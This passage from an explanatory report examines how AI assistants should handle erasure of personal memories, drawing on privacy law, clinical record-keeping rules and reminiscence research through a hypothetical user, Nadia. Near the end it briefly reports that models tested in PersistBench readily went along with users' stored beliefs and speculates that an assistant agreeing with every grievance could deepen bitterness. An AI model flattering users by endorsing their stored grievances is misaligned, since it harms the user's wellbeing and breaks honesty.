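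Assembly Bill 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. A provider therefore can't argue that an embedding is exempt just because it is a list of numbers. The amendment doesn't settle whether an inference came from the consumer.

If the inference is wrong, Californians can ask the business to correct it, because the right to correct covers inaccurate information that a business maintains about a consumer, wherever it came from. The GDPR has a similar right. Neither right helps when the assistant has guessed correctly, and an accurate guess about money or health may be the one that the person most wants removed.

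### How organizations handle requests in practice

*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (EDPB, 2026) presents the results of a 2025 review by 32 data-protection authorities of how organizations handle erasure. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and 23 gathered facts, mostly through a shared questionnaire. Of 7,943 controllers contacted, 764 responded. More than half were public bodies, and most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so the survey is better evidence of common mistakes than of how AI companies perform. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

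Seventeen authorities found controllers whose procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. Some organizations could not locate all the data a request covered, and one assumed the right to erasure didn't cover personal data in emails. Others thought letting people close an account was the same as erasing their data, even though the data stayed in internal systems. An assistant's provider would make a similar mistake if it deleted a memory but kept the chat it came from.

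More than a dozen authorities reported problems with how controllers applied exceptions to the right to erasure. Some controllers applied them automatically, without examining the individual case or recording their reasons. Most controllers rejected either very few requests or more than half. High refusal rates can be legitimate, and the authorities that took enforcement action found the refusals justified overall. But an organization that keeps no record of its reasons can't show that its refusals were justified. Malta's authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quote, because no law required the insurer to keep the data.

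Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers left backups out of erasure by default and waited for newer copies to overwrite them. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup can be unwise, because an organization may need an intact copy after a ransomware attack. An organization that leaves a backup unedited for this reason should keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Without such a list, restoring a backup after a server failure in November could bring back the plan that Nadia's provider deleted in September. The EDPB has not yet settled what "without undue delay" means for backups, and says it may issue guidance.

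Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the ones the EDPB describes are much smaller. The Dutch authority fined one company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests, and a Finnish parking firm had to pay €70,000 for several violations, including keeping data for too long.

Many controllers anonymized data instead of deleting them, which is acceptable only if nobody can identify the person afterwards. Several authorities found organizations that had only masked some details or replaced names with codes. Incomplete anonymization is a particular risk with conversations. If a provider removed Nadia's name and account number from her chats, a colleague could still recognize her from her miscarriage in March, her brother's drinking and her wish to leave a particular employer. The same risk applies to the de-identified chats that OpenAI exempts from deletion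 and the reviewed chats that Google keeps. If a chat still identifies Nadia after the provider unlinks it from her account, her right to erasure still applies to it.

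## When clinical records must be kept

If Nadia asked her clinic to erase the medication dose from her patient record, the clinic would probably refuse, and the law would usually support the refusal.

### Why clinics refuse

According to the Florida Board of Medicine's *Standards for Adequacy of Medical Records*, physicians in Florida keep records to plan care and follow a patient's condition over time, provide evidence of the treatment, document what clinicians told each other, and protect the legal interests of the patient, the hospital and the physician. The records must justify the treatment and list the drugs the patient received.

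These purposes apply even to mistakes. Suppose the clinic's assistant mishears Nadia's doctor and enters 50 milligrams instead of 15. Another doctor relies on the record and renews the prescription at 50, and Nadia becomes ill. If the clinic then deleted the wrong figure, the second doctor would appear to have chosen 50 for no reason, and the next clinician would have no explanation for Nadia's symptoms.

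For this reason, *Amending patient and service user records*, guidance from England's National Health Service (NHS), tells staff to leave a wrong entry readable when they correct it. On paper, they put a single line through the error, initial it and write the correct information. Electronic systems log each change in an audit trail. If a regulator or court orders staff to delete something, they should comply only once they are certain they have made the strongest case for keeping it and lost.

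The GDPR's public-health exception to the right to erasure also covers the care of individual patients, so clinical records can be exempt from erasure. Cegedim Rx's *GDPR patient medical record retention and the right to erasure*, a guide from a pharmacy software company, lists medical diagnosis and the provision of health or social care among the exceptions. The exception for patient care applies only if the person responsible for the data has a duty of professional secrecy, as a doctor does. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

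### How long the duty lasts

In England, retention periods come from NHS England's *Records Management Code of Practice* (2021), which applies to the NHS and its contractors. In the United States, they come mainly from state law. The federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors use and share health information, but its Privacy Rule sets no retention period for medical records, according to the Department of Health and Human Services page *Am I required to keep the decedent’s information for 50 years*. Providers may destroy records when state or other law allows.

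The English periods in the table come from NHS England's *Appendix II*, and the American ones come from the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 70* and the Florida Board of Medicine's *Medical Records of Physicians Relocating or Terminating Practice; Retention, Disposition, Time Limitations*.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| England: adults, unless another category applies | 8 years |
| England: children | Until the 25th birthday, or the 26th if treatment ended at 17 |
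| England: mental health | 20 years, or 10 years after death |
| England: maternity | 25 years |
| England: family doctor's record of a living patient | No end date |
| Massachusetts: hospitals and clinics | 20 years after discharge or final treatment |
| Florida: physicians | 5 years after the last contact with the patient |

In England, the retention period usually starts when care ends or the patient dies, and it restarts if the record comes back into use, according to the introduction to NHS England's *Appendix II*. If a hospital clinic discharged Nadia in December 2026, it would have to keep her record until at least December 2034, and a new course of treatment in 2030 would make that date later. If her illness was long-term or might return, the period would be 20 years. Staff must review a record before destroying it, and a public inquiry can stop them from destroying records at all.

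Family doctors' records can be kept much longer. When a patient moves to a new practice, the old one transfers the record and, where possible, deletes its own copy. If a patient leaves and nobody knows why, the record is kept for 100 years. NHS England has said it is reviewing these rules so that records aren't kept longer than necessary after someone leaves a practice.

Florida's period is much shorter, at five years. The Florida Board of Medicine warns physicians that this may not be long enough to protect them against "adverse actions", so many have a reason to keep records longer. In Massachusetts, hospitals and clinics must tell patients about their policy on destroying records and notify the state's health department before destroying any.

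### What a patient can have instead

A patient who can't have an entry erased can ask the clinic to correct it. In England, patients can do this in person or in writing, and an organization that agrees should make the change within a month. If the clinician believes the entry is factually correct, it stays. For example, a doctor may record a likely diagnosis and rule it out a week later. The record of the first diagnosis is still accurate, because it shows what the doctor thought at the time. The patient can have a comment added to explain why they disagree. They can also complain to the organization and then to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, or go to court.

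HIPAA gives American patients a right to have their records amended. The provider has 60 days to act on a request, according to MICA's *Requests for Amending Medical Records*, guidance from a malpractice insurer, or it must explain the delay in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) lists four grounds for refusal:

- Someone else created the information, unless the patient has a reasonable basis to believe that its originator can no longer act on the request.
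- It isn't part of the set of records that the provider uses to make decisions about patients.
- The patient has no right to inspect it.
- It is accurate and complete.

The last ground would let a provider refuse a request from Nadia to remove a correct dose. Even if the provider accepts a request, it may not remove anything. It must at least identify the affected records and attach or link the amendment, according to the rule's text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

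If the provider refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement. The provider may write a rebuttal, but must give the patient a copy. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) then requires the provider to link the request, the refusal, the statement and any rebuttal to the disputed entry. When the provider later discloses that entry, it must include these documents or an accurate summary of them. This helps a patient who thinks a diagnosis is unfair, since the next doctor will see both views, but it doesn't help someone who wants the subject removed from the record, because it adds more text on that subject.

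Restricting access comes closer to what such a patient wants. Digital Health's *NIGB says don't delete information* (2009) reported that the National Information Governance Board, an NHS advisory body, had proposed that staff should never completely remove information from an electronic patient record. The board's guidance, described in Digital Health's *NIGB issues guide to changing records*, required a complete audit trail but let the organization hide it from the clinicians treating the patient. An investigator could then still see a corrected error that clinicians no longer saw in everyday care.

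This is silencing, except that a few people can still open the record for specific reasons. It suits some entries better than others. A physiotherapist treating Nadia's knee doesn't need to read about her miscarriage, but hiding her current dose from someone about to prescribe another drug could injure her. HIPAA also lets patients ask a provider to limit how it uses or shares their information, although the provider can usually refuse.

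Psychotherapy notes are the clearest example of a record with separate access. HIPAA defines them as a mental health professional's notes on what a patient said in a counseling session, kept apart from the rest of the medical record. With few exceptions, the provider needs the patient's authorization to disclose them, even to another clinician treating the patient. The definition excludes prescriptions, test results, and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms and progress, so it would not cover Nadia's dose. HHS explains that the notes are particularly sensitive and usually useful only to the therapist who wrote them.

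### The effect on what patients tell their doctors

Critics of permanent records argue that a rule meant to keep records complete could make them less so, because it discourages patients from being honest. Someone who knows that a note about drug use will last for decades may not mention the drug use, and the doctor then prescribes without knowing about it.

Defenders of permanent records reply that deletion on request would make every record less reliable. If a record didn't mention a drug, a doctor couldn't tell whether the patient had never taken it or had deleted the entry. They add that if a patient is afraid an employer or relative will read the record, confidentiality addresses that fear more directly, because the clinic can keep the record from that person and leave the entry in place for the doctor.

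This reply is less convincing for patients who don't want the record to exist at all, perhaps because they worry about a data breach. Only a set date for deleting the record helps them. Under English rules, sexual assault referral centers keep records for 30 years, or 10 years after death, because it may be a long time before someone can bring a case. But NHS England warns that keeping them indefinitely, just in case, may break data-protection law.

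Those who defend keeping clinical records have the stronger argument when it comes to prescriptions, because a drug missing from the record can lead to physical harm. Their argument is much weaker for everything else a patient says during a visit, which AI tools now record in full but a doctor writing notes by hand would mostly leave out.

### Tools that take notes in the clinic

An ambient scribe is an AI tool that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note for a professional to check. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that the tool also creates an audio stream, a transcript and data about the visit, all of which a vendor holds. It also reports that many American practices began using a scribe because one physician tried it, liked it and told a partner. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check that their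 organization has approved a product before using it.

English clinics don't need explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care, but they must be open about it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, the clinic could delete the recording and transcript, according to NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* (information governance staff). The signed summary is a derived memory, but it is also the clinical record, so the clinic must keep it even after deleting the recording and transcript.

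Massachusetts made a similar distinction before AI scribes existed. In *Notification of Destruction of Medical Records*, Dreyer (2009) told hospitals and clinics that they had to keep scans and raw psychological test data for only five years if the signed reports stayed in the record for the full 20.

Vendors and hospitals keep recordings and transcripts for very different periods. UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot for up to 90 days, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets six years for recordings, transcripts and notes. When a clinician deletes an item, it disappears from the account but stays in encrypted storage for the rest of the six years, which Commure attributes to data-retention regulations. HIPAA probably isn't the whole explanation, because it generally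 doesn't require a contractor to keep health data after its service ends, according to HHS's *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI*. A clinic should ask the vendor which regulation applies.

Deleting recordings quickly protects privacy, but a recording may be the only proof of whether the doctor said 15 or 50. Even if it is kept, the patient may not be able to use it. *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, written by Henry for the American Medical Association, reports that a trial judge in Washington state ruled that such recordings serve an "administrative purpose" and that a patient had no legal right to one. If other courts agree, long storage will put patients' privacy at risk without giving them evidence they can use. A sensible retention period would give the patient time to read the note and challenge it, and 14 days may be too short for that.

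The health lawyer Alaap Shah recommends separating what these tools produce into three groups, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*. Content that a clinician has reviewed belongs in the medical record, drafts follow their own retention policy, and system logs go into technical files. A clinic can then delete a draft without altering the medical record.

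### Chatbots and health workspaces

Nadia doesn't create a clinical record by typing her dose into a consumer chatbot. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, and OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists no consumer plan. If she asks for erasure, the company that runs the chatbot therefore can't cite a clinical duty to keep the data. The GDPR's exception for care doesn't apply either, because no professional with a duty of secrecy is responsible for the chat. But HIPAA's limits on disclosure also don't cover what she tells the chatbot, as they would if she told her doctor.

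Health workspaces are harder to classify. When an outside company handles patient information for a clinic, HIPAA requires a contract called a business associate agreement. OpenAI offers one for products such as ChatGPT for Healthcare. It covers ordinary chats, projects and the shared memory feature, but not improved memory, the broad summary that ChatGPT keeps revising. Improved memory is off by default in these workspaces. Administrators can turn it on, but OpenAI warns users not to enter patients' health information when using it.

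Clinicians would find that condition hard to meet, because improved memory can draw on a user's past chats. A doctor might discuss Nadia's dose in a chat that the agreement covers, and ChatGPT could then, without being asked, add it to a memory that the agreement doesn't cover. Limiting memory to a single project doesn't solve this, since OpenAI states that the agreement doesn't apply there either.

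The clinic remains responsible for patient information wherever its staff put it. The clinic should leave improved memory off for anyone who handles it. If a patient's details are already in that memory, the clinic should copy anything relevant to treatment into the patient's record and then erase the rest.

### Two copies of one dose

If Nadia asks both her clinic and her personal assistant to erase the dose, the clinic should refuse and the assistant should comply. The clinic needs the dose to prescribe safely and explain its past decisions, and it has a duty to keep the record. The assistant's provider has no such duty, and no doctor relies on its copy.

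The clinic's refusal should cover only the record itself. Its scribe may also have left a recording, a transcript and an unsigned draft, which the clinic can delete once a professional has checked the entry and Nadia has had time to dispute it. The clinic should tell her what it is keeping and for how long, and offer to correct the entry, add her comment or restrict access by staff who don't need it. If she wants both a correction and a copy of her whole record, she should ask for the correction first, because NHS England warns staff that changing a record after someone has requested access to all of it would be a crime.

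Nadia can have her personal assistant erase the saved memory and the chat it came from. The assistant should first check whether it uses the dose for anything, such as a daily reminder, so that she doesn't lose the reminder by accident. If she has connected the assistant to her clinic's patient portal, "forget my dose" should apply only to the assistant's own copies. The assistant shouldn't pass the request on to the clinic unless she asks. It should also stop importing the dose, or the memory will return the next time it reads the portal.

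### What assistants can borrow from medicine

The retention schedule is the most useful part of clinical record-keeping for AI providers to copy. NHS England publishes how long to keep each type of record, when that period starts and what happens when it ends, whereas a saved memory in most assistants has no end date. A provider could publish a similar schedule, keeping details of a job search for a few months and a food allergy indefinitely, and ask the user before extending any period.

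An assistant shouldn't copy the rule that restarts the retention period whenever someone uses a record. Renewed use of a hospital record usually means that the patient has come back for treatment. Under the same rule, a memory that an assistant kept retrieving would never expire, which is also the flaw in automatic decay.

Where an electronic system allows it, NHS England expects a small entry to remain as evidence that a record was destroyed, together with a log. An assistant could keep a similar entry with a date and a reference number. Unlike Gemini's leftover note about cats, the entry would not show what the deleted memory was about.

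The analogy fails mainly because clinics keep records against patients' wishes for the sake of other people who rely on them, while only the user relies on an assistant's memory in a personal account. A professional also decides what to write in a patient record, checks it and answers for it, whereas an assistant's memory is mostly a by-product of conversation and usually unchecked. Keeping an old version readable after a correction protects a doctor who acted on it, but in an assistant it would mainly preserve what the user wanted to remove. Adding a statement of disagreement to an entry also makes little sense when the user could delete the entry.

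An assistant's memory could become more like a clinical record if doctors started to use it. Nadia's doctor might ask her to log side effects with her personal assistant, then use the log to adjust her dose. Someone might later need the log to understand that decision. The clinic should copy the relevant entries into its own record at the appointment, so that she remains free to delete hers.

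## What reminiscence research shows about painful memories

Retention rules for Nadia's clinic don't help with her memory of the miscarriage, because no one else relies on it. The relevant question is how being reminded of the miscarriage affects her. Psychologists have studied related questions for about sixty years, mostly in older people, in research on reminiscence, or recalling events from one's own past, deliberately or not.

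### Why people look back

In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Butler challenged the common view that old people who dwell on the past are in mental decline. He proposed that people approaching death carry out a "life review", in which they go back over their past, whether or not they intend to, and try to settle unresolved conflicts. According to *Reminiscence through the Lens of Social Media* (Thomas and Briggs, 2016), this review can raise self-esteem and reduce fear of the future, but it can also leave someone feeling that they have failed. Researchers now treat looking back as something people do at every age.

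In the 1990s the psychologist Jeffrey Webster asked what people use their memories for. His questionnaire, the Reminiscence Functions Scale, has 43 items about reasons for thinking of the past, covering eight functions. The table defines each function and gives the three groups described in *Emotions Are Salient in Prosocial Reminiscences* (Cappeliez, 2020).

| Function | What the person uses the memory for | Group |
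|---|---|---|
| Identity | Working out who they are and finding meaning in their life | Self-positive |
| Problem solving | Dealing with a present difficulty by recalling how they handled earlier ones | Self-positive |
| Death preparation | Coming to terms with the fact that life ends | Self-positive |
| Bitterness revival | Going back over old hurts and unfair treatment | Self-negative |
| Boredom reduction | Filling a dull or empty present | Self-negative |
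| Intimacy maintenance | Staying close to someone who has died or gone away | Self-negative |
| Conversation | Telling stories to connect with others | Prosocial |
| Teaching and informing | Passing on a lesson | Prosocial |

Remembering one event can serve several of these functions. Nadia might think about March to feel close to the child she was expecting, to go over a doctor's careless remark, or to comfort a friend who has just had a miscarriage. The note in her assistant's memory would be the same each time. If the function matters more than the topic, sorting memories by topic won't identify the ones that will hurt.

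### Bitterness revival and low mood

Bitterness revival, or looking back to revive old problems, has some of the most consistent links with poor mental health. In a sample of 420 people, *Functions of reminiscence and mental health in later life* found that older adults who did this were less satisfied with life and more distressed. Korte, Bohlmeijer and colleagues (2011), in *Reminiscence and adaptation to critical life events in older adults*, studied 171 Dutch people with mild to moderate depressive symptoms and an average age of 64. Bitterness revival and boredom reduction were both associated with more depressive symptoms. When the researchers analyzed four functions together, only bitterness revival was independently linked to depressive symptoms and to lower life satisfaction.

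Grief is closer to Nadia's situation. Wolf, Strack and Bluck (2021), in *Adaptive and harmful autobiographical remembering after the loss of a loved one*, surveyed two groups of people in Germany who considered themselves actively grieving. The 59 people in the first group reported how they used memories in general, and the 55 in the second reported how they used memories of the person who had died. People who more often remembered in self-negative ways reported stronger grief. The correlations were 0.41 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, so self-negative remembering accounts for about 17% and 30% of the variation in grief.

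In the second group, though, people who grieved more tended to think about the dead person more in every way, including self-positive remembering (0.35) and sharing memories with others (0.27). The self-negative score also includes remembering the dead to stay close to them, and the grief questionnaire covers longing for the person who died, so part of the correlation between them probably comes from measuring the same feeling twice.

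Bitterness revival resembles rumination, which is repetitive thinking about one's distress, its causes and its consequences. *Ruminative and mood associations for age differences in social and directive reasons* (Ricarte, Ros and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 215 young and 219 older adults. Depressive rumination correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.49 in the young group and 0.52 in the older one. How often people used memories to plan or to connect with others had almost no correlation with depressive symptoms, ranging from −0.10 to 0.13, so looking back a lot isn't a warning sign in itself. The paper also distinguishes abstract questions, such as "Why do bad things always happen to me?", from concrete ones about how an event came about. Earlier research links the abstract kind to poor problem solving in depressed people.

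These correlations don't show that reviving bitter memories makes people depressed. Low mood may bring bitter memories to mind, or a cruel divorce may cause both the bitterness and the depression. *I will keep your memory! Reasons for remembering lost loved ones*, a study of 100 bereaved adults, found that people's reasons for remembering were strongly associated with how emotional the memory was and how they were coping with the loss, but the causation could run in either direction.

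Studies that follow people over time provide slightly better evidence. King, Cappeliez and colleagues (2019), in *Functions of reminiscence in later life*, surveyed 411 older adults, most of them in Canada, three times about eight months apart. Self-negative functions in the first survey predicted physical health in the second, and self-positive functions predicted both physical health and psychological distress. But the analysis used reminiscence data from the first survey and health data from the later ones, so some participants may already have been unwell at the start. An earlier paper, *Functions of reminiscence and the psychological well-being of young-old and older adults*, reported similar links over 16 months in groups of 196 and 215. The two groups total 411 people, so the papers probably describe the same participants and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

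### What the trials found

A trial can do better by assigning some people to reminisce and others not to. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of reminiscence therapy on psychological outcome among older adults*, collected 27 studies of 1,755 people aged 60 or over without obvious cognitive impairment. Twelve of the studies, with 711 participants, supplied enough data on depressive symptoms to combine. Because the studies used different questionnaires, the researchers converted each result to a standardized mean difference:

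$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{reminiscence}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The combined result was −0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had reminiscence therapy ended up with fewer symptoms than about 73% of the control group. That figure would be 61% or 83% at the ends of the interval, so the benefit could be small or large.

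The studies' results also differed. The statistic $I^2$ estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. It was 74% for the ten studies of group sessions and 77% for the four that lasted less than eight weeks. Results from later follow-ups varied so much that Xu, Li and colleagues didn't combine them. Six of the 27 studies weren't randomized trials, and 43% of the randomized ones didn't clearly describe how they kept recruiters from knowing which group the next person would join. There was also some sign, from the spread of results, that some studies with disappointing results were never published.

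A larger analysis, *Effects of reminiscence interventions on depression and anxiety* (2024), found almost the same average. Across 195 randomized trials with more than 14,000 participants, depressive symptoms improved by 0.60 standard deviations after treatment and 0.51 about 24 weeks later. The short-term benefit was larger for people who started with more psychological symptoms. For anxiety, the improvement shrank from 0.44 to 0.23 at follow-up, and to a nonsignificant 0.09 after correcting for possibly missing studies. Here too, 70% to 80% of the variation in the depression results came from differences between trials. Participants knew which treatment they were getting and mostly rated their own symptoms, which tends to inflate benefits.

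It is also hard to separate the effect of remembering from the effect of company. In the larger analysis, reminiscence looked less effective when the control group did another activity, such as discussing current events, than when it received only usual care or was on a waiting list. Allen, Doyle and Roche (2020), in *The Impact of Reminiscence on Autobiographical Memory, Cognition and Psychological Well-Being*, tested this directly in a small trial. They assigned 36 healthy Irish adults over 60 to reminisce in a group, to talk in a group about the present and future, or to wait. The groups met for an hour a week for six weeks, with topics such as schooldays for the reminiscence group and learning new skills for the other. Reminiscing did not improve memory, thinking or well-being compared with the other two conditions.

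With only 14 people in the reminiscence condition, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and participants who already felt well had little room to improve. *Uses of Reminiscence in Dementia Care* (Abu Khait and Shellman, 2020) reviewed 26 studies and found mixed effects, partly because the studies had no standard way of running a session.

Overall, the trials make it likely that organized reminiscence moderately reduces depressive symptoms in older people who want to take part, especially those who are already struggling. Their willingness matters for an assistant. People joined these trials because they were interested in reflecting on their past, and someone who has asked never to hear about an event again is not in that group.

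### What a session has that a reminder lacks

"Reminiscence therapy" covers several activities. The 2024 analysis distinguishes simple reminiscence from life review. Simple reminiscence is recalling memories to feel better, often in a group. In life review, people go through good and bad memories in a planned order, with help evaluating both. Life review therapy is a more intensive version for people with serious mental health problems. It had the largest short-term effect on depression, although its participants also had the most room to improve.

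After a person recalls an event in life review, a counselor helps them understand it differently or notice how they coped. *The stories we live by*, a University of Twente thesis, found that life review appears to work partly by discouraging people from reminiscing to revive bitterness or relieve boredom. It also strengthens people's sense of control over their lives, and group members learn that others have problems too. The thesis recommends training counselors specifically to encourage these processes.

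Researchers running such a course may also know a lot about the people in it. The plan for one Dutch trial, *Prevention of depression and anxiety in later life*, included asking participants about past episodes of major depression and about any bereavement, divorce or similar event in the previous three years.

By contrast, an assistant might add "since you lost a pregnancy in March" to an answer about vitamins. Nadia hasn't agreed to discuss the miscarriage, may be at work, and gets no help with any feelings this brings up. Xu, Li and colleagues warn that even in therapy, recalling negative events can deepen unpleasant memories and prolong low mood, and they recommend structured, positive themes over free recall. That warning comes from their discussion of earlier work, and their pooled trials didn't test it.

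Unlike a notification, an assistant can ask a question, respond to the answer and stop when told to. It is unclear whether such a conversation would work like life review, and a counselor's training would be the hardest part to replace.

### Trying to keep a memory out of mind

Reminders of the miscarriage may hurt Nadia, but psychologists long advised against trying to put such memories out of mind, largely because of one experiment. In *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (1987), Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. On average, they thought of it more than once a minute. When the researchers then told them to think of the bear, they did so more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start.

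Wegner later explained this rebound effect by arguing that to suppress a thought, part of the mind has to keep checking for it, which keeps the thought within reach. In a second experiment, students who could think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind had a weaker rebound. A meta-analysis of 28 controlled studies (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001) found a small to moderate rebound overall.

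In *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (2001), Michael Anderson and Collin Green had participants learn pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then showed participants the first word of a pair and told them either to recall the second or to keep it out of mind. Participants had to suppress some words as many as 16 times. On a final test, they recalled fewer of the suppressed words than of the words they had learned but not seen since, and the more often they had suppressed a word, the less likely they were to recall it.

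Other laboratories had trouble repeating this. Bulevich and colleagues did not find the effect in any of the three experiments reported in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm* (2006). In a meta-analysis of 25 studies, *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2021), Stramaccia and colleagues found a small to moderate effect of 0.28 in healthy people. The effect was weaker in people with anxiety or depression, who might most want to suppress memories.

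Both lines of research can be right. Wegner's students had to avoid a thought for minutes at a time with nothing to react to, while Anderson's participants saw a specific reminder and kept one memory from coming to mind.

Zulkayda Mamat and Anderson tested the second method outside the laboratory in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023). During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults in 16 countries listed fears about their future, along with hopes and neutral events, and chose a cue word for each. They spent about 20 minutes a day for three days looking at some of the cue words and blocking the events from their minds without distracting themselves. Sixty-one were randomly assigned to practice on fears and 59 on neutral events.

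The suppressed fears became less vivid and caused less anxiety, and participants remembered less about them. The researchers found no rebound. Participants also reported less anxiety and depression after training, and the improvement in depression lasted three months. Among people with probable post-traumatic stress, scores on measures of poor mental health fell by an average of 16% in those who had suppressed fears and 5% in those who had suppressed neutral events.

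This result seriously challenges the advice never to suppress a thought, but it comes from one study of a three-day program with self-reported symptoms. The participants also practiced suppressing thoughts about things they feared might happen, whereas Nadia's miscarriage has already happened, and she may not want its details to fade.

The dispute is sharpest over trauma. Ehlers and Clark's *A cognitive model of posttraumatic stress disorder* (2000) holds that pushing the memory away and avoiding reminders help keep the disorder going, because the person doesn't reinterpret what happened. Several well-supported treatments therefore ask patients to go over the event in detail with a therapist. On the other side, Mary and colleagues' *Resilience after trauma* (2020) reports brain scans of 102 people exposed to the 2015 Paris attacks, who did the same kind of task with neutral material. The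 47 without post-traumatic stress disorder controlled intrusive memories much as unexposed people did, while in the 55 with the disorder that control was disrupted. The scans can't show whether weak control led to the disorder or resulted from it.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "avoidance" for both staying away from reminders and stopping a memory when faced with one. People in Anderson's task have to look straight at the reminder while they practice stopping the memory. Someone who stays away from every reminder never gets that practice, so his results don't support hiding all reminders from a trauma survivor. Nor does Ehlers and Clark's model justify showing someone reminders unexpectedly, without a therapist.

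Neither side tested what happens when an assistant keeps quiet about a memory. When it does, Nadia doesn't have to monitor her thoughts, and she can still think or talk about March whenever she likes, so the white-bear result is a poor argument against silencing.

### Software that brings back old entries

A few studies come closer to what an assistant does. Pensieve, a system built at Cornell University, emailed people their own old social media posts or general questions about their past. In *Pensieve* (2010), Peesapati and colleagues described five months of use by 91 people, all of whom had signed up for the emails. They reported that participants valued the spontaneous prompts and the chance to write about what they remembered.

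In *Echoes from the Past* (2013), Isaacs and colleagues measured the well-being of people using Echo, a smartphone app that let them record everyday experiences, including bad ones, and later brought the entries back for them to reflect on. Over three deployments, 44 users produced more than 12,000 recordings and reflections, and their well-being improved on four psychological measures. This is the most encouraging result for a product that resurfaces the past. But Echo's users knew their entries would come back, and they wrote a new response when they did. Someone who mentions a miscarriage to an assistant while asking about time off hasn't agreed to be reminded of it or to write about it again.

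In a study by Thomas and Briggs, 14 adults aged 25 to 69 spent about 45 minutes choosing material from their own Facebook accounts for a printed book. When they read it a couple of weeks later, they enjoyed rediscovering forgotten jokes and exchanges, and most expected to share the book with family or friends. The researchers contrast these self-selected books with the automatically compiled biographies in earlier work, which viewers could find creepy.

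*Remembering past emotions* (Nazareth, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 Dutch residents aged 66 to 86 in their homes. Each had supplied up to three happy and three sad memories, which the researchers put into a digital book on a tablet. After discussing each memory, participants rated how they had felt when the event happened and how they felt now. They felt much less negative about the sad events now. The paper connects this with the fading affect bias, the tendency for emotions attached to bad memories to fade faster than those attached to good ones. Participants gave both ratings on the same occasion, so the difference reflects how their view of the event had changed over the years and doesn't show that the tablet helped. The study also excluded anyone with traumatic experiences.

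If emotions usually fade, an assistant's note about them can become outdated even if it was true when written. "Devastated by miscarriage" may describe Nadia in April but no longer fit two years later, while the assistant still answers as if it did. This is an inference from ratings by people much older than Nadia, but it is a good reason to store what happened without describing how she felt.

### What this supports for an assistant

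The evidence doesn't justify a provider raising a painful memory unprompted and presenting that as good for the user. In the trials, people benefited from sessions they had chosen, usually spread over several weeks and led by someone. The evidence also doesn't show that a single unwanted reminder causes lasting harm. The argument for staying quiet is that wrongly staying silent is easier to correct than wrongly speaking up, because Nadia can bring up the miscarriage herself but can't unread a sentence about it.

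When she does bring it up, refusing to talk would be a mistake. The studies of grief and rumination suggest that the assistant should pay attention to how she is using the memory. Concrete questions, such as what would help this week, are safer than joining her in asking why it happened to her. The bigger risk may be an assistant that remembers every grievance and agrees with it. A friend eventually gets tired of hearing about the careless doctor, but an assistant is available every night, and the models tested in PersistBench readily went along with stored beliefs. No study has measured whether this increases bitterness revival, though it is easy to imagine that it would.

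All of this extrapolates far beyond the people studied. Participants in the 195 trials were 70 years old on average. None of the trials took place in Africa, and only two were in Central or South America. The grief studies mostly covered people who had lost partners, parents, other relatives or children, and they don't report on miscarriage separately. The study of sad memories included no trauma survivors, and almost none of the research included people who would rather not look back.

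None of these studies tested an assistant that saves a remark from one conversation and uses it in another. A direct test would randomly assign consenting users to an assistant that may raise past events, one that discusses them only if the user brings them up, or one with no memory. It would then track their mood and rumination for several months. Providers already run comparisons of this kind on new features, so the main obstacle is ethical, since a careful researcher would hesitate to let an assistant raise past events with the people whose reactions matter most.

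## Choosing whether to delete, silence or keep a painful memory

There is no research on assistants that bring up the past, so Nadia has to use other evidence to decide what to do with the memory of the miscarriage. People have complained about unwanted reminders from software for more than a decade. In one study, people were asked what they had done with their digital belongings after a breakup and how that turned out.

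### Reminders nobody asked for

In December 2014 Facebook promoted "Year in Review", which assembled a user's posts from the past year into an album. The web designer Eric Meyer had avoided making one. His six-year-old daughter Rebecca had died that June, on her birthday, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014). Facebook still put an ad for the album in his feed, with her photograph on a festive background and the caption "Eric, here's what your year looked like!"

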